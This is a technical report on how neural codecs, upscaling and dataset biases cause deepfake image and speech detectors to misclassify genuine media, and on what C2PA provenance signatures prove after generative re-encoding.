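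To find out whether detectors treat JPEG compression as a sign that an image is genuine, Grommelt and colleagues trained one on GenImage, a large dataset of real and generated images. When they compressed the fakes, the detector accepted many of them as genuine. JPEG might simply have erased the traces of generation, so they also tested uncompressed photographs of real faces, which have no such traces. The detector classified 80 per cent of these correctly, rising to 95 per cent after light JPEG compression (quality 95) and 100 per cent at quality 60.

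The detectors had also learned to use image size as a cue. Each generator in GenImage produces pictures of one fixed size, and detectors misclassified genuine photographs more often when they were close to that size. When Grommelt and colleagues removed both biases from the training data, two standard network designs gained more than 11 percentage points of accuracy on pictures from generators they hadn't been trained on.

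This bias makes neural codecs a bigger problem for detectors. A photograph saved straight from a camera as JPEG AI has upsampling traces and lacks the JPEG damage that such a detector associates with genuine photographs, so the detector may flag it for both reasons.

The biases persisted after researchers knew about them. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a detection method that seemed to improve on GenImage when the pictures were heavily compressed. Half of that improvement disappeared when the researchers first saved all the pictures at the same JPEG quality. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in Chameleon, a benchmark of pictures from the web, every genuine picture is exactly 500 pixels wide but only one of the 11,170 generated ones is, so a detector could separate them almost perfectly by width alone. A detector's published accuracy may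 therefore be a poor guide to how it will classify a photograph from a new phone or codec.

The evidence for video is more reassuring, though narrow. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) deliberately trained detectors on genuine clips in one conventional format, MPEG-4 Part 2, and generated clips in another, H.264. Only one of the networks was noticeably affected. The paper didn't test neural codecs. A face-reenactment codec would be a far harder test, because a network generates nearly every frame of a genuine video call.

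### Soft and upscaled photographs

Some real pictures look synthetic to detectors even though they haven't passed through any neural network. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) ranked 50,000 real pictures by how fake its detector rated them. Pictures near the top included a soft-focus photograph of a brown bear, whose fur had lost its fine texture, and an Impressionist painting of a cat.

Pandey measured this effect for several methods by setting each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5 per cent of ordinary genuine pictures, then testing it on slightly blurred ones. AEROBLADE flagged 48 per cent of the blurred photographs from GenImage. This method passes a picture through an image generator's encoder and decoder and treats the picture as synthetic if it comes back almost unchanged. Pictures from that generator change little because its decoder made them, but blurry photographs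 also change little because they contain little detail to lose.

Training can largely correct this. The paired version of Pandey's own detector, which compares a picture with its re-encoded copy, flagged 40 per cent of the blurred photographs. After he added blurred genuine pictures to its training data, that rate fell to 4 per cent, but the share of fakes it caught also fell, by 8.6 percentage points. A platform that cares about false accusations would probably accept that trade-off.

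Upscaled photographs are harder to assess. Generative upscalers also have upsampling layers, and *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou et al., 2026) cites earlier studies in which detectors flagged genuine pictures that a generative model had reprocessed. Its own experiment used Real-ESRGAN, a popular GAN-based upscaler. One detector's AUC dropped from 0.95 to 0.53, another's only from 0.70 to 0.68, and a third's rose from 0.65 to 0.78, whereas conventional enlargement changed no score by more than 0.03. Results vary so much between detectors that a verdict on an upscaled picture means little unless the detector's makers have tested it on such pictures. The paper does not report false positives separately, so its figures don't show how often a detector would flag a genuine 100x photograph from a Pixel phone. The same processing can also hide forgeries, since it cut TruFor's F1 score for locating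 edits in the paper's collection from 0.78 to 0.21.

Ordinary compression still causes errors in newer systems. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) combines five detectors, which together misjudged 106 of 2,000 pictures, 66 of them genuine. The misjudged pictures had a median of 2.1 bits per pixel, compared with 2.9 for the rest.

### How many alarms are right

Even a small rise in false positives matters when fakes are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 files on a platform is fake, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine files. Among 100,000 files, the detector flags 95 of the 100 fakes and 999 of the 99,900 genuine files, so 8.7 per cent of its flags are correct.

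Now let the false positive rate rise to 20 per cent while everything else stays the same. The detector flags 19,980 genuine files along with the 95 fakes, and fewer than 0.5 per cent of its flags are right. In general, the share of correct flags is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of files that are fake, d the share of fakes the detector catches, and f its false positive rate. For half of the flags to be right in this example, f would have to be below 0.1 per cent.

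A false positive rate of 20 per cent is plausible. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary photographs and 96 per cent of heavily compressed JPEG AI pictures would reach that rate if the latter made up a fifth of genuine uploads. This is a forecast, because JPEG AI is not yet in everyday use. The wrong accusations would fall mostly on people whose phone or messaging service uses the codec.

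The starting odds matter just as much. Suppose an editor has good reason to doubt a clip and thinks it equally likely to be fake or genuine. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a flag raises the probability of a fake to 99 per cent. At 20 per cent, a flag raises it to 83 per cent, which still helps the editor decide whether to investigate. The same detector can therefore help with a single disputed file even if it is nearly useless for screening millions. In both cases, the user needs to know the false positive rate for files with the same processing history, which a single published accuracy figure does not provide.

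### Captured, reconstructed or fabricated

If "real" and "fake" no longer cover all cases, a classifier could have a third label for genuine recordings that a neural network has rebuilt. Speech researchers already draw this distinction, according to *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026). The label would work for pictures only if the pixels contain enough information to tell these cases apart.

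*Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* offers the best evidence that they do. A codec and an image generator both have a decoder, but only the codec rounds its grid of numbers to save space. To look for signs of rounding, the researchers pass a picture through another codec's encoder, which produces 320 separate grids, or channels. For each channel y they compute

φ = (y · round(y)) / (‖y‖ ‖round(y)‖)

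which measures how closely the values match their own rounded versions. The values 2.1, −0.9 and 3.0 round to 2, −1 and 3, and φ is 0.999. The values 0.2, −0.3 and 0.4 all round to zero, and φ counts as 0. Strong compression empties whole channels in this way. The average was therefore 0.49 for JPEG AI pictures at 0.06 bits per pixel and 0.81 at 0.75, against 0.84 for generated pictures.

A simple classifier used the 320 scores to separate JPEG AI photographs from generated pictures. It was trained on 700 photographs at a single bitrate and 700 pictures from Stable Diffusion XL. Its accuracy was between 92 and 99 per cent at every bitrate from 0.06 to 0.75 bits per pixel. On generators absent from its training data, accuracy was 98 per cent for an older Stable Diffusion, 95 per cent for DALL-E 2, 84 per cent for Adobe Firefly and 54 per cent, barely better than chance, for Glide. Shrinking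 the pictures to 70 per cent of their size reduced accuracy to 63 per cent for JPEG AI photographs at 0.75 bits per pixel and 62 per cent for Firefly.

These tests compared two classes at a time. In a separate test, the researchers used correlations between the colour channels to try to tell uncompressed photographs from JPEG AI versions. The best variant was right 71 to 86 per cent of the time, and they want more than 90 per cent for practical use. They suggest using the rounding cue to adjust the confidence of an existing detector. That could work if JPEG AI raises the scores of genuine and fake pictures by similar amounts, since software could then apply a higher threshold to files that show signs of rounding.

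Pandey passed genuine photographs through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, which rebuild a picture much as a neural codec does. Detectors that he had trained on generated pictures flagged only 15 to 25 per cent of these copies. Detectors trained on the copies themselves, using the middle layers of the same general-purpose network, flagged 98 per cent, so reconstruction leaves traces that a detector can learn. Several recent methods use such copies as stand-ins for fakes so that their designers don't have to collect pictures from every generator. But a detector trained this way learns to call a reconstructed photograph fake, which is the mistake that a third label is meant to prevent.

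The traces are also specific to each decoder and easily damaged. Pandey matched pictures to the decoder that produced them using a method that needs no training. It caught 94 to 100 per cent of the pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion when it had the exact decoder, but 7 to 42 per cent when it had a nearly identical one. His trained detectors lost 19 to 27 percentage points after one resize and JPEG save, or after a mild blur, and a picture that someone forwards a few times will usually have gone through something similar. JPEG AI is comparatively easy to detect because the standard fixes its few decoders. The face-video standard lets every receiver choose its own generator, so a classifier would have to recognize decoders that its designers have never seen.

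A bigger difficulty is that the three labels overlap. JPEG AI would round the numbers of a generated picture just as it rounds those of a photograph, so the rounding cue would presumably mark both as compressed. It can't show whether the picture was a photograph or generated before compression. A photograph with one pasted-in face is partly captured and partly fabricated, and a neural codec would reconstruct all of it.

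Cannas and colleagues expect that once neural networks process nearly all media, forensic analysts will have to ask whether the processing was harmful or innocuous. A classifier can help identify which decoder last processed a file if the decoder is known and nobody has resized the picture since. But it cannot tell from pixels alone whether the processing was harmful, because a codec that sends only a caption, as Text+Sketch can, may produce the same picture for a real event and an invented one.

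## Is speech from a neural codec real or fake?

A neural audio codec turns recorded speech into a sequence of code numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the sound from them. Many voice generators now produce the same kind of sequence from text and pass it to the same kind of decoder. Traces of the decoder therefore show what produced the waveform, but not whether a person spoke the words.

### From waveform to codes and back

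A waveform is a list of air-pressure measurements. At 16,000 measurements a second and 16 bits each, speech takes 256 kilobits per second. The codec's encoder converts each short stretch, or frame, into a smaller list of numbers. A quantizer then finds the closest match in a codebook, a numbered set of such lists fixed during training, and the sender transmits only the number of the matching entry.

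A single codebook of practical size would be too coarse, so EnCodec, from Meta, and DAC, from the software company Descript, use several in a row, each approximating the remainder left by the earlier ones. Suppose a frame's list had only two numbers, (0.9, 0.4). The closest entry in the first codebook might be (1.0, 0.0), leaving (−0.1, 0.4). The closest entry to that remainder in the next codebook might be (0.0, 0.5). The sender transmits the positions of these two entries in their codebooks. The receiver looks up the entries, adds them to get (1.0, 0.5), and passes the result to a decoder network, which generates the waveform.

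Each entry number in a 1,024-entry codebook takes 10 bits, so with eight codebooks and 50 frames a second, the speech takes 50 × 8 × 10 = 4,000 bits per second, a 64th of the original. In *SoundStream*, Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues (2021) reported that listeners rated their codec at 3 kilobits per second above Opus, the conventional codec behind many internet calls, at 12. Their codec ran in real time on a phone's processor. They trained it partly as a GAN, so its decoder is generative. Google's speech codec Lyra-V2 uses a later version of the model.

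Because a codec draws its codes from a fixed list, a language model can also learn to predict the next code much as it predicts the next word. *CodecFake+* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which the generator receives a text and a short sample of someone's voice, already converted to codes, and predicts the codes for that voice speaking that text. The codec's decoder then turns the predicted codes into sound. A three-second voice sample can be enough. The decoder does the same calculation whether the codes came from a caller's phone or from a language model. The voice generator MARS5 uses EnCodec, a codec that Meta developed for compression.

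### Speech that never arrived

A call can contain synthesized speech even when both phones use a conventional codec. Internet calls travel in packets that typically hold 20 milliseconds of sound each, and some packets get lost. The receiver can't wait for them, so its software fills the gap with a plausible continuation of what it has just played, a technique called packet-loss concealment. Older software relied on hand-tuned rules. *Real-Time Packet Loss Concealment With Mixed Generative and Predictive Model* (2022) describes a neural version that uses less than 14 per cent of a laptop processor core. One model predicts the acoustic features of the missing speech, and another generates the samples.

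The developers of Opus added neural concealment in version 1.5 and reduced its processor use to about 1 per cent of a core. It is off by default, and a company that builds a calling app has to switch it on. It runs only on the receiving device, so the talker's phone has no record of what the listener heard.

Filling a gap of 20 milliseconds rarely matters, because most speech sounds last longer than that. But packets often go missing in bursts, and a burst can remove a whole word. If a caller says "I didn't sign it", the packets carrying "n't" are lost, and the software fills the gap smoothly, the listener may hear "I did sign it". An audible gap would at least have warned the listener that something was missing.

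The Opus developers noted that a generative model could easily fill any gap with plausible words, but they wanted listeners to "hear the same words that were spoken". Each packet can therefore also carry a compact, rough description of up to a second of earlier speech, which adds 12 to 32 kilobits per second. After a loss, the receiver can resynthesize the missing words from the next packet that arrives.

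*Deep Audio Redundancy (DRED) Extension for the Opus Codec* (Valin and Buethe, 2026), a draft internet standard, specifies 20 acoustic features that the encoder computes every 10 milliseconds. Eighteen describe the spectrum, and the other two describe the pitch and the voicing, which separates a sound like "z" from one like "s". The features don't include the exact waveform, so a neural network on the listener's device generates a new one from them. The resulting speech keeps the talker's words and sounds similar to the original, but its signal differs considerably.

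The first model tended to slur speech at very low bitrates, so the Opus developers retrained it for version 1.6, released in December 2025. That version also has an optional network that generates the frequencies between 8 and 20 kilohertz without any data about them from the sender. The developers argue that this is safe because all the phonetic information lies below 8 kilohertz. They don't generate missing frequencies for narrower telephone sound, where they consider it unreliable.

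### One operation, two labels

Researchers who build detectors for fake speech call genuine recordings bona fide and imitations spoof. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition of the field's largest public challenge. Its main test has 138,688 bona fide clips and 542,086 spoofed ones, made with text-to-speech systems, voice conversion and attacks designed to fool detectors. Many clips of both kinds were then run through codecs, including EnCodec at 1.5 to 24 kilobits per second, and kept their labels, so in this test a person's speech is still bona fide after EnCodec resynthesizes it.

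*CodecFake* (2024) labelled real speech passed through a neural codec as fake. Detectors trained on ASVspoof data usually had equal error rates above 30 per cent on its resynthesized clips. The equal error rate is a detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine clips it flags as fake equals the share of fake clips it accepts as genuine, so 0 is perfect and 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Under the ASVspoof 5 rules, a detector that accepted real speech passed through a codec would have been right.

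The CodecFake label is a practical choice, as is training image detectors on reconstructed photographs. Many voice generators are proprietary, whereas real speech passed through a codec is easy to make and goes through the same final stage as the generators' output. Chen and colleagues therefore ran about 43,000 real training clips through 31 codec models to make 1.3 million stand-ins for fakes, then tested detectors on speech from 17 actual generators.

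### What each label does to a detector

Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026) compared the two labels directly in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio*. They extended the ASVspoof 5 dataset with fakes from six recent code-based generators, keeping its rules on how speakers overlap between genuine and fake clips. They also passed genuine speech through four of the generators' codecs: EnCodec, DAC, Mimi and XCodec2. Fakes from two of the generators appear only in the test set.

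Two detectors built on XLS-R, a large network pre-trained on speech in many languages, had equal error rates of 9 and 8 per cent on the ASVspoof 5 test after training on that challenge's data. The rates rose to 33 and 31 per cent on the new fakes, and to 45 and 41 per cent when the genuine clips had also been through a codec.

Training on the new dataset reduced the error to about 10 per cent for uncoded genuine speech, but it stayed above 20 per cent for coded genuine speech. One detector's error was 31 per cent on genuine clips that had passed through Mimi, 25 per cent for EnCodec and 18 per cent for DAC, all codecs used by generators that supplied fakes for the training set. The error was 11 per cent for XCodec2, which none of the training fakes used. The detector had learned to treat a codec's traces as a sign of fakeness, so training it to catch a generator's fakes also made it more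 likely to misclassify real callers as fake if their apps use the same codec.

Xiao and colleagues then gave each genuine training clip a 50 per cent chance of being replaced by a version passed through one chosen codec. They labelled these versions genuine in some runs and fake in others. The test always counted coded genuine speech as genuine. The table shows the same detector's equal error rates, calculated from the changes they report.

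| Codec added in training | Labelled genuine, tested on uncoded speech | Labelled genuine, tested on coded speech | Labelled fake, tested on uncoded speech | Labelled fake, tested on coded speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 22.1% | 10.7% | 22.1% |
| EnCodec | 11.0% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 27.4% |
| Mimi | 8.7% | 11.3% | 11.5% | 27.0% |
| DAC | 7.9% | 13.4% | 16.0% | 30.6% |
| XCodec2 | 12.7% | 21.7% | 11.3% | 21.3% |

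The fake label predictably did badly on coded speech, because the test counted that speech as genuine. The results on uncoded speech are more informative, since the fake label was supposed to help there by training the detectors to recognize codec-based fakes. With EnCodec, Mimi and DAC, it made both detectors worse. DAC preserves so much of the original that labeling its output fake probably trained the detectors to flag genuine speech as fake. With the genuine label, codec traces appeared in both classes, so the detectors had to rely on other evidence.

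Labelling codec speech as genuine can also make fakes harder to detect. CSM, one of the generators, uses Mimi as its decoder. After the detectors had learned that speech from Mimi could be genuine, their error on CSM's fakes rose from 7.5 to about 14 per cent for one detector and from about 4 to 16 per cent for the other. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the right label depends on the codec's purpose. They recommend the genuine label for codecs designed for compression and find the fake label more effective for those designed for speech generation.

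Their averages support only the first half of this advice. Mimi is their main example of a codec designed for generation, yet labeling its speech genuine gave much lower errors than labeling it fake on both tests. The fake label makes sense for an examiner who is mainly worried about CSM. It would be unfair to a caller whose app uses Mimi, because the caller spoke the words regardless of what the codec was designed for.

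### False alarms from encoding alone

Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection*, passed the genuine clips in the ASVspoof 2019 test set through neural codecs and left the fakes unchanged. They then ran three recent detectors with their developers' published weights. Performance dropped significantly with every codec except DAC. Because the fakes had not changed, the whole drop came from detectors flagging real speech as fake, much as JPEG AI makes image detectors flag real photographs.

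Cuccovillo and colleagues trace the difficulty of telling neural codec speech from fake speech to the way speech synthesizers work. One stage turns text, or another person's voice, into acoustic features, and a final stage turns these features into a waveform. Mistakes in rhythm or intonation arise in the earlier stage, but the network in the final stage leaves stronger traces, which detectors learn to pick up. Earlier studies they review found detectors relying on silences, background noise and frequency bands that contain no speech. A neural codec has the same kind of final stage and leaves the same kind of traces.

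Moussa, Bergmann and Riess showed what these traces look like in *Unmasking Neural Codecs* (2024). When they fed a pure tone of 1,000 hertz to a neural codec, some of the tone's energy came out at other frequencies. In speech, the errors were most noticeable above 4 kilohertz. A simple classifier that used only the spectrum told coded from uncoded speech with an average accuracy of 96 per cent for Lyra-V2 and EnCodec and 91 per cent for DAC, which left the weakest traces. A classifier trained on Lyra-V2 was right only 53 per cent of the time on the other two codecs, so the method is unreliable for a codec it has not been trained on.

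DAC's good result also depends on the bitrate. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that DAC at 0.5 kilobits per second raised one detector's equal error rate to 63 per cent, worse than guessing. The researchers then ran tests with only the genuine speech coded and with only the fakes coded. At low bitrates, DAC and EnCodec mainly made genuine speech look fake. Another codec, X-Codec, mainly hid signs that speech was fake. Raising a detector's threshold would reduce false alarms on DAC-coded speech but let through even more of the fakes that X-Codec hides.

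Kim and colleagues suggest changing the codec. They added small trainable parts to DAC, which increased its size by 1.75 per cent, and trained them to preserve both the sound and the information a detector needs. At 0.5 kilobits per second, that detector's error fell from 63 to 14 per cent. The errors of two other detectors, not used in the training, fell to 15 and 13 per cent. Sound quality was about the same as after similar training without the detector. But the fakes in this test date from 2019, before generators commonly used codec codes, so the result may not carry over to current fakes.

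False alarms also give people a way to discredit a genuine recording. Cuccovillo and colleagues warn that anyone can easily pass it through a neural codec and then cite the detector's result as evidence that it is fake. They want detector developers to train on neurally encoded genuine speech and label it natural. In their view, an ideal detector would classify all resynthesized real speech as natural, including the clips that CodecFake labels fake.

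*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* tested seven existing detectors on 158,713 clips run through seven neural codecs. The detectors trained on resynthesized speech as a stand-in for fakes did worst. One had an equal error rate of 1 per cent on a collection of uncompressed speech and 51 per cent after neural compression.

The researchers then trained their own detector on pairs of clips, the original and a coded copy with the same label, and penalized it for representing the two differently. Under neural compression, its average error was 12.8 per cent, compared with 28.7 per cent for the existing detectors. On speech from actual codec-based generators in CodecFake+, however, the paired training raised the model's error from 22 to 31 per cent, while the detectors trained on stand-ins had errors of 4 to 10 per cent. On the dataset by Xiao and colleagues,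 the paired training lowered the error from 29 to 23 per cent, so its effect depends on the fakes being tested.

### Whether a machine made the sound or the person said the words

Newer detectors have nearly solved the problem for EnCodec under the ASVspoof 5 rules. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024), an entry in that year's challenge, had an error of 1.2 per cent on uncompressed speech but did far worse on clips processed with MP3 and then EnCodec. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports errors of 2.9 to 3.5 per cent across ten codec conditions, including EnCodec. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a company's report on its own product, gives 0.28 per cent for EnCodec.

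The ARCAS detector also did well on CodecFake+, which labels real speech that has passed through a neural codec as fake, while the other benchmark labels it as real. For 28 of the 31 codecs in CodecFake+, the detector flagged all 755 clips of such speech. It may have learned to recognize particular codec versions or recording styles, but these scores don't show how it decides which decoded speech to flag. A bank that bought the detector because of both results would not know what to expect when a customer's app adopts a new codec.

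The benchmarks disagree because one label has to answer two questions: whether a network made the waveform, and whether the person said the words.

| Recording | Did a network generate the waveform? | Did the person say these words? |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine speech sent through EnCodec | Yes | Yes |
| Lost packets resynthesized from data the talker's phone sent | Yes, in the gap | Yes, unless the synthesis garbled them |
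| Lost packets filled by concealment alone | Yes, in the gap | Unknown in the gap |
| A recording with one word replaced by a speech editor | Only for that word | Not that word |
| A cloned voice reading a text | Yes | No |
| A recording of a human impressionist | No | No |
| A genuine recording with the word "not" cut out | No | Not that sentence |

Current detectors struggle most with recordings in which a single word has been replaced. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *PartialEdit*, built a collection of such edits and found that detectors trained on an older collection of partly fake speech failed on them. When Selvarajan and colleagues ran the detector ARCAS on one-word edits, it caught 31 per cent of those made with one speech editor and 37 per cent of those made with another. When the whole file had also passed through the editor's codec, it caught all of them, although the altered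 words were the same. They infer that ARCAS responds to codec traces across the file and not to the edit. Such a detector could miss a changed word in a recorded confession and flag an unedited copy that had passed through a codec.

A platform that has to label machine-generated sound may only need to know how the waveform was made, but a court or a bank usually needs to know whether the person said the words. Some methods come closer to answering that second question by comparing a disputed recording with reference recordings of the supposed speaker, as facial-motion fingerprinting does for video calls. Cuccovillo and colleagues see an advantage in this because it doesn't require knowing which generators exist. But the comparison raises more false alarms when the reference recordings are old or come from a different acoustic setting, and the large networks that perform best may be matching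 the microphone or the room instead of the voice. Even a perfect voice match wouldn't reveal that someone had cut the word "not" from a recording, since every remaining sound would be the person's own.

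## What does a provenance signature prove after re-encoding?

A provenance signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a particular file and some statements about its history. Re-encoding produces a different file, so the old signature no longer matches and someone has to sign again. If the new file needs a generative decoder, even the new signature covers only the compressed data, and the displayed picture may contain detail that no signer saw.

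### Inside a manifest

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body under the Linux Foundation, writes the specification for Content Credentials. The current version in July 2026 was 2.4, according to its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a C2PA white paper from the same month, describes what a manifest contains under that version. A manifest's basic unit is the assertion, a statement about the file, such as which device captured it. A claim lists the assertions, and a digital signature covers the claim.

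Cryptographic hashes link these parts. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and in practice nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same code. The signing software hashes the file and stores the result as one of the assertions, called the hard binding. It then hashes every assertion, puts those hashes into the claim, and signs the claim with a secret key. If someone later changes the picture, it no longer matches the hard binding. Similarly, a changed assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and a changed claim no longer matches the signature.

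Every standard manifest has exactly one hard binding. The manifest usually sits inside the file it describes, so the hash has to skip the manifest itself. In an example in version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA (2026) leaves out 4,213 bytes, starting at byte 9,960, and hashes the rest.

One assertion lists actions, such as cropping. The list must include either "created", for a new file, or "opened", for one made from an existing file. An opened file also has an ingredient assertion, which links it to the earlier version and can include that version's manifest. Ingredients can also be material an editor placed in the picture or a prompt a user gave to an AI model.

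The signer does not vouch for everything in a manifest. Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, from May 2025, lets software include assertions gathered from elsewhere and does not attribute them to the signer. The time listed beside an action is also untrusted by itself. For stronger evidence, the signer can get a time-stamp from an independent authority, which shows that the manifest existed by the stamped time.

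### One photograph from phone to screen

Suppose a bystander photographs the crowded square, and the picture includes a van with an 8 on its number plate. The phone processes the image before it hashes and signs the file, so the signature also covers any detail that the camera software synthesized. For this exact file, the hash matches and the signature is intact. A checking tool reports "Trusted" if the signer is on C2PA's trust list, and otherwise only "Valid".

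The bystander posts the photograph, and the platform makes a smaller copy. The picture looks the same, but the bytes have changed, so the phone's hash no longer matches. What a viewer can learn now depends on how the platform handles the phone's manifest. If the platform leaves it in place, a checker finds a genuine signature, but for the original file. If the platform drops it, the checker finds nothing. C2PA's implementation guidance describes this kind of loss as common on social media. The platform can also sign its own manifest, with the actions "opened" and "transcoded", a new hash, and the phone's manifest as an ingredient.

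Signing again preserves the history, so viewers can still see that the phone signed something, but they have to rely on the platform's check that it was this photograph. The platform checks the phone's hash when it imports the photograph and records the result. Nobody can repeat that check from the smaller copy, because it does not contain the bytes that the phone hashed, as C2PA acknowledges in its explainer.

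The platform's signature may also cover changes the platform doesn't know about. If someone crops a signed picture with software that ignores Content Credentials, and another program later signs the result, C2PA treats the later signer as implicitly attesting to the crop. By the same logic, if the bystander's messaging app had passed the photograph through a generative codec before it reached the platform, the platform's signature would implicitly cover any detail the codec had synthesized.

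Suppose the platform delivers its copy in a generative format. The viewer's device receives the file, the hash matches, and the signature is intact. Then the decoder draws the picture and turns the 8 into a 6. Every check has still passed, because the checks cover only the file, which the decoder did not change.

| Stage | Does the hash match? | Whose signature applies? | Who vouches for what the viewer sees? |
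|---|---|---|---|
| The phone saves the photograph | Yes | The phone's | The phone's signer |
| The platform re-encodes it and leaves the old manifest | No | The phone's, for a different file | Nobody |
| The platform re-encodes it and drops the manifest | There is no hash to check | Nobody's | Nobody |
| The platform re-encodes it as an ordinary JPEG and signs again | Yes, for the new file | The platform's | The platform |
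| The platform re-encodes it in a generative format and signs again | Yes, for the compressed file | The platform's | Nobody, for detail the decoder adds |
| The viewer takes a screenshot | There is no hash to check, unless the viewer's device adds one | Nobody's, unless the viewer's device signs | The viewer's device, if it signs |

The deployment guidance advises people not to share screenshots because they can lose the embedded credentials. With a generative format, however, a screenshot may be the only file that preserves what the viewer saw. If the viewer saw a 6, the signed file might show an 8 when opened with another decoder.

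### Signing a file and vouching for a picture

The picture that a generative decoder displays depends on four things:

Y = G(B, w, s, z)

Here B is the compressed file, w the decoder's weights, s its settings (such as the realism control in Multi-Realism), and z any random noise it uses. The hard binding fixes only B. For an ordinary JPEG, that almost determines the displayed picture, because every decoder adds up the same 64 wave patterns and two correct decoders return almost the same result. With a generative codec, two people could get the same "Trusted" result for the same file and see different number plates. To vouch for the displayed picture, a signer would have to fix w, s and z as well, or sign the decoded pixels.

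C2PA's definitions do not address this difference. Version 2.3 defines digital content as the part of a file that represents the actual content, "such as the pixels of an image", along with technical information such as encoding parameters. It defines a hard binding as one or more hashes that identify the file or a portion of it. Neither definition mentions a decoder. C2PA uses "authenticity" to mean a set of facts, such as the hard binding, that software can check cryptographically for tampering. By that definition, the photograph with the wrong digit is still authentic because nobody tampered with the file.

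Some of the rules do concern how a file will appear. Software that leaves bytes out of the hash must ensure that nothing an attacker puts there could materially affect the interpretation of the file. For video, C2PA's implementation guidance warns against leaving out any part that can alter the presentation or that refers to outside content the signer wants to protect. These rules prevent hidden changes to the bytes, but they would not help with a face-video stream that includes a web identifier for its generator. A hash can protect the identifier, but not the generator at that address, and it can't make the receiver use that generator.

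Manifests can also include a thumbnail, a small picture of the file as it looked at signing, and the signature covers it. If the thumbnail is in a conventional format, a viewer can compare it with the decoder's output. C2PA defines a code that software can use to report a mismatch between the thumbnail and the main picture. The comparison might expose missing people but would rarely expose a wrong digit, because a digit 40 pixels wide in the photograph shrinks to 4 pixels in a thumbnail one-tenth as wide.

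### Transcoded, enhanced or edited

A platform that signs a re-encoded photograph has to choose an action to describe what it did. In version 2.2, C2PA defines three that might apply to a neural codec:

| Action | What it covers | Editorial? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoded | "A conversion of one encoding to another", including changes of resolution, bitrate or format | No |
| Enhanced | Enhancements "such as noise reduction, multi-band compression, or sharpening" | No |
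| Edited | General changes to the content that count as editorial | Yes |

The version 2.3 glossary defines an editorial transformation as one that alters the intent or meaning of the content. Re-encoding with a generative codec fits the definition of "transcoded", because it converts one encoding to another and usually lowers the bitrate. But if the codec turns an 8 into a 6, it changes the meaning, so the same step is also an editorial transformation. The two definitions are compatible only if changing the encoding never changes the meaning, and the miscompressions that Hofer and Böhme collected show that it can.

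The label a signer chooses affects what the signer asserts. If a manifest lists only publishing, transcoding and repackaging (moving the content to another container without re-encoding it), C2PA treats this as the signer's assertion that nobody has made an editorial change since the earlier version. If a codec changed the meaning of one picture in a thousand, a platform that signed a million copies as transcoded would unintentionally make about a thousand false assertions. To find them, the platform would have to decode every copy and check for changes of meaning, and it may not know which decoder its viewers will use.

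A signer can also state that the list of actions is complete. Without that statement, readers of the manifest may assume there were other, unlisted changes. In version 2.3, C2PA recommends that signers always say whether the list is complete. But even an honest, complete list covers only actions taken before signing, so it can't include what the viewer's decoder does later.

### Source types

Actions describe what happened to a file, and a source type describes where its content came from. C2PA takes most of its source types from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The definitions below come from docs.rs' *c2pa 0.79.4*, the documentation for an open-source library that handles manifests, except the one for fully generated media, which follows the wording of the July white paper.

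| Source type | Definition | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| digitalCapture | "Captured from a real-life source using a digital camera or digital recording device" | A single exposure with ordinary processing |
| computationalCapture | Several frames from a real scene, merged automatically using signal processing or "non-generative AI" | A phone's night mode, if no generative model is involved |
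| algorithmicallyEnhanced | A correction by algorithm "without changing the main content of the media", which a person initiated or configured | YouTube's sharpening of Shorts, if the company described it accurately |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | "Augmentation, correction or enhancement using a Generative AI model" | A 100x zoom that uses a diffusion model |
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | Media that a trained model made entirely, without existing media as a primary input | A picture from a text prompt |
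| virtualRecording | "Live recording of virtual event based on Generative AI and/or captured elements" | Possibly a recorded avatar meeting |

Learned zoom is the easiest of the difficult cases. Google describes the model behind the Pixel's 100x zoom as generative, which rules out computationalCapture and points to compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia. A manifest can also record which region of a picture the model changed, as a rectangle, circle or polygon. A phone that sharpens the background but leaves a person unchanged could mark the background as altered. If a manifest gives no region, the library's documentation advises readers to assume anything might have changed.

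C2PA's own guidance could lead a developer to choose too mild a label for a learned zoom. In its July white paper, C2PA illustrates a generative AI change to an existing file with the action "enhanced" and the source type trainedAlgorithmicMedia. Under version 2.2, "enhanced" means a non-editorial change, and the white paper's table reserves that source type for media created entirely by a model. The source type may be meant to describe only the material that the model added. But a developer who copied the example for a learned zoom would still be telling viewers that the change was non-editorial, even if the model had invented a number plate.

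No source type fits a generative codec well. The photograph of the square began as a digital capture, and the compressed file contains only a description of that capture. The invented detail does not exist until somebody decodes the file, so there is nothing generated to label at the time of signing. The decoded picture fits compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia, because a generative model has added to a real photograph. If a codec sends only a caption, the extreme case, the output nearly meets the definition of trainedAlgorithmicMedia, although it stands in for a real photograph.

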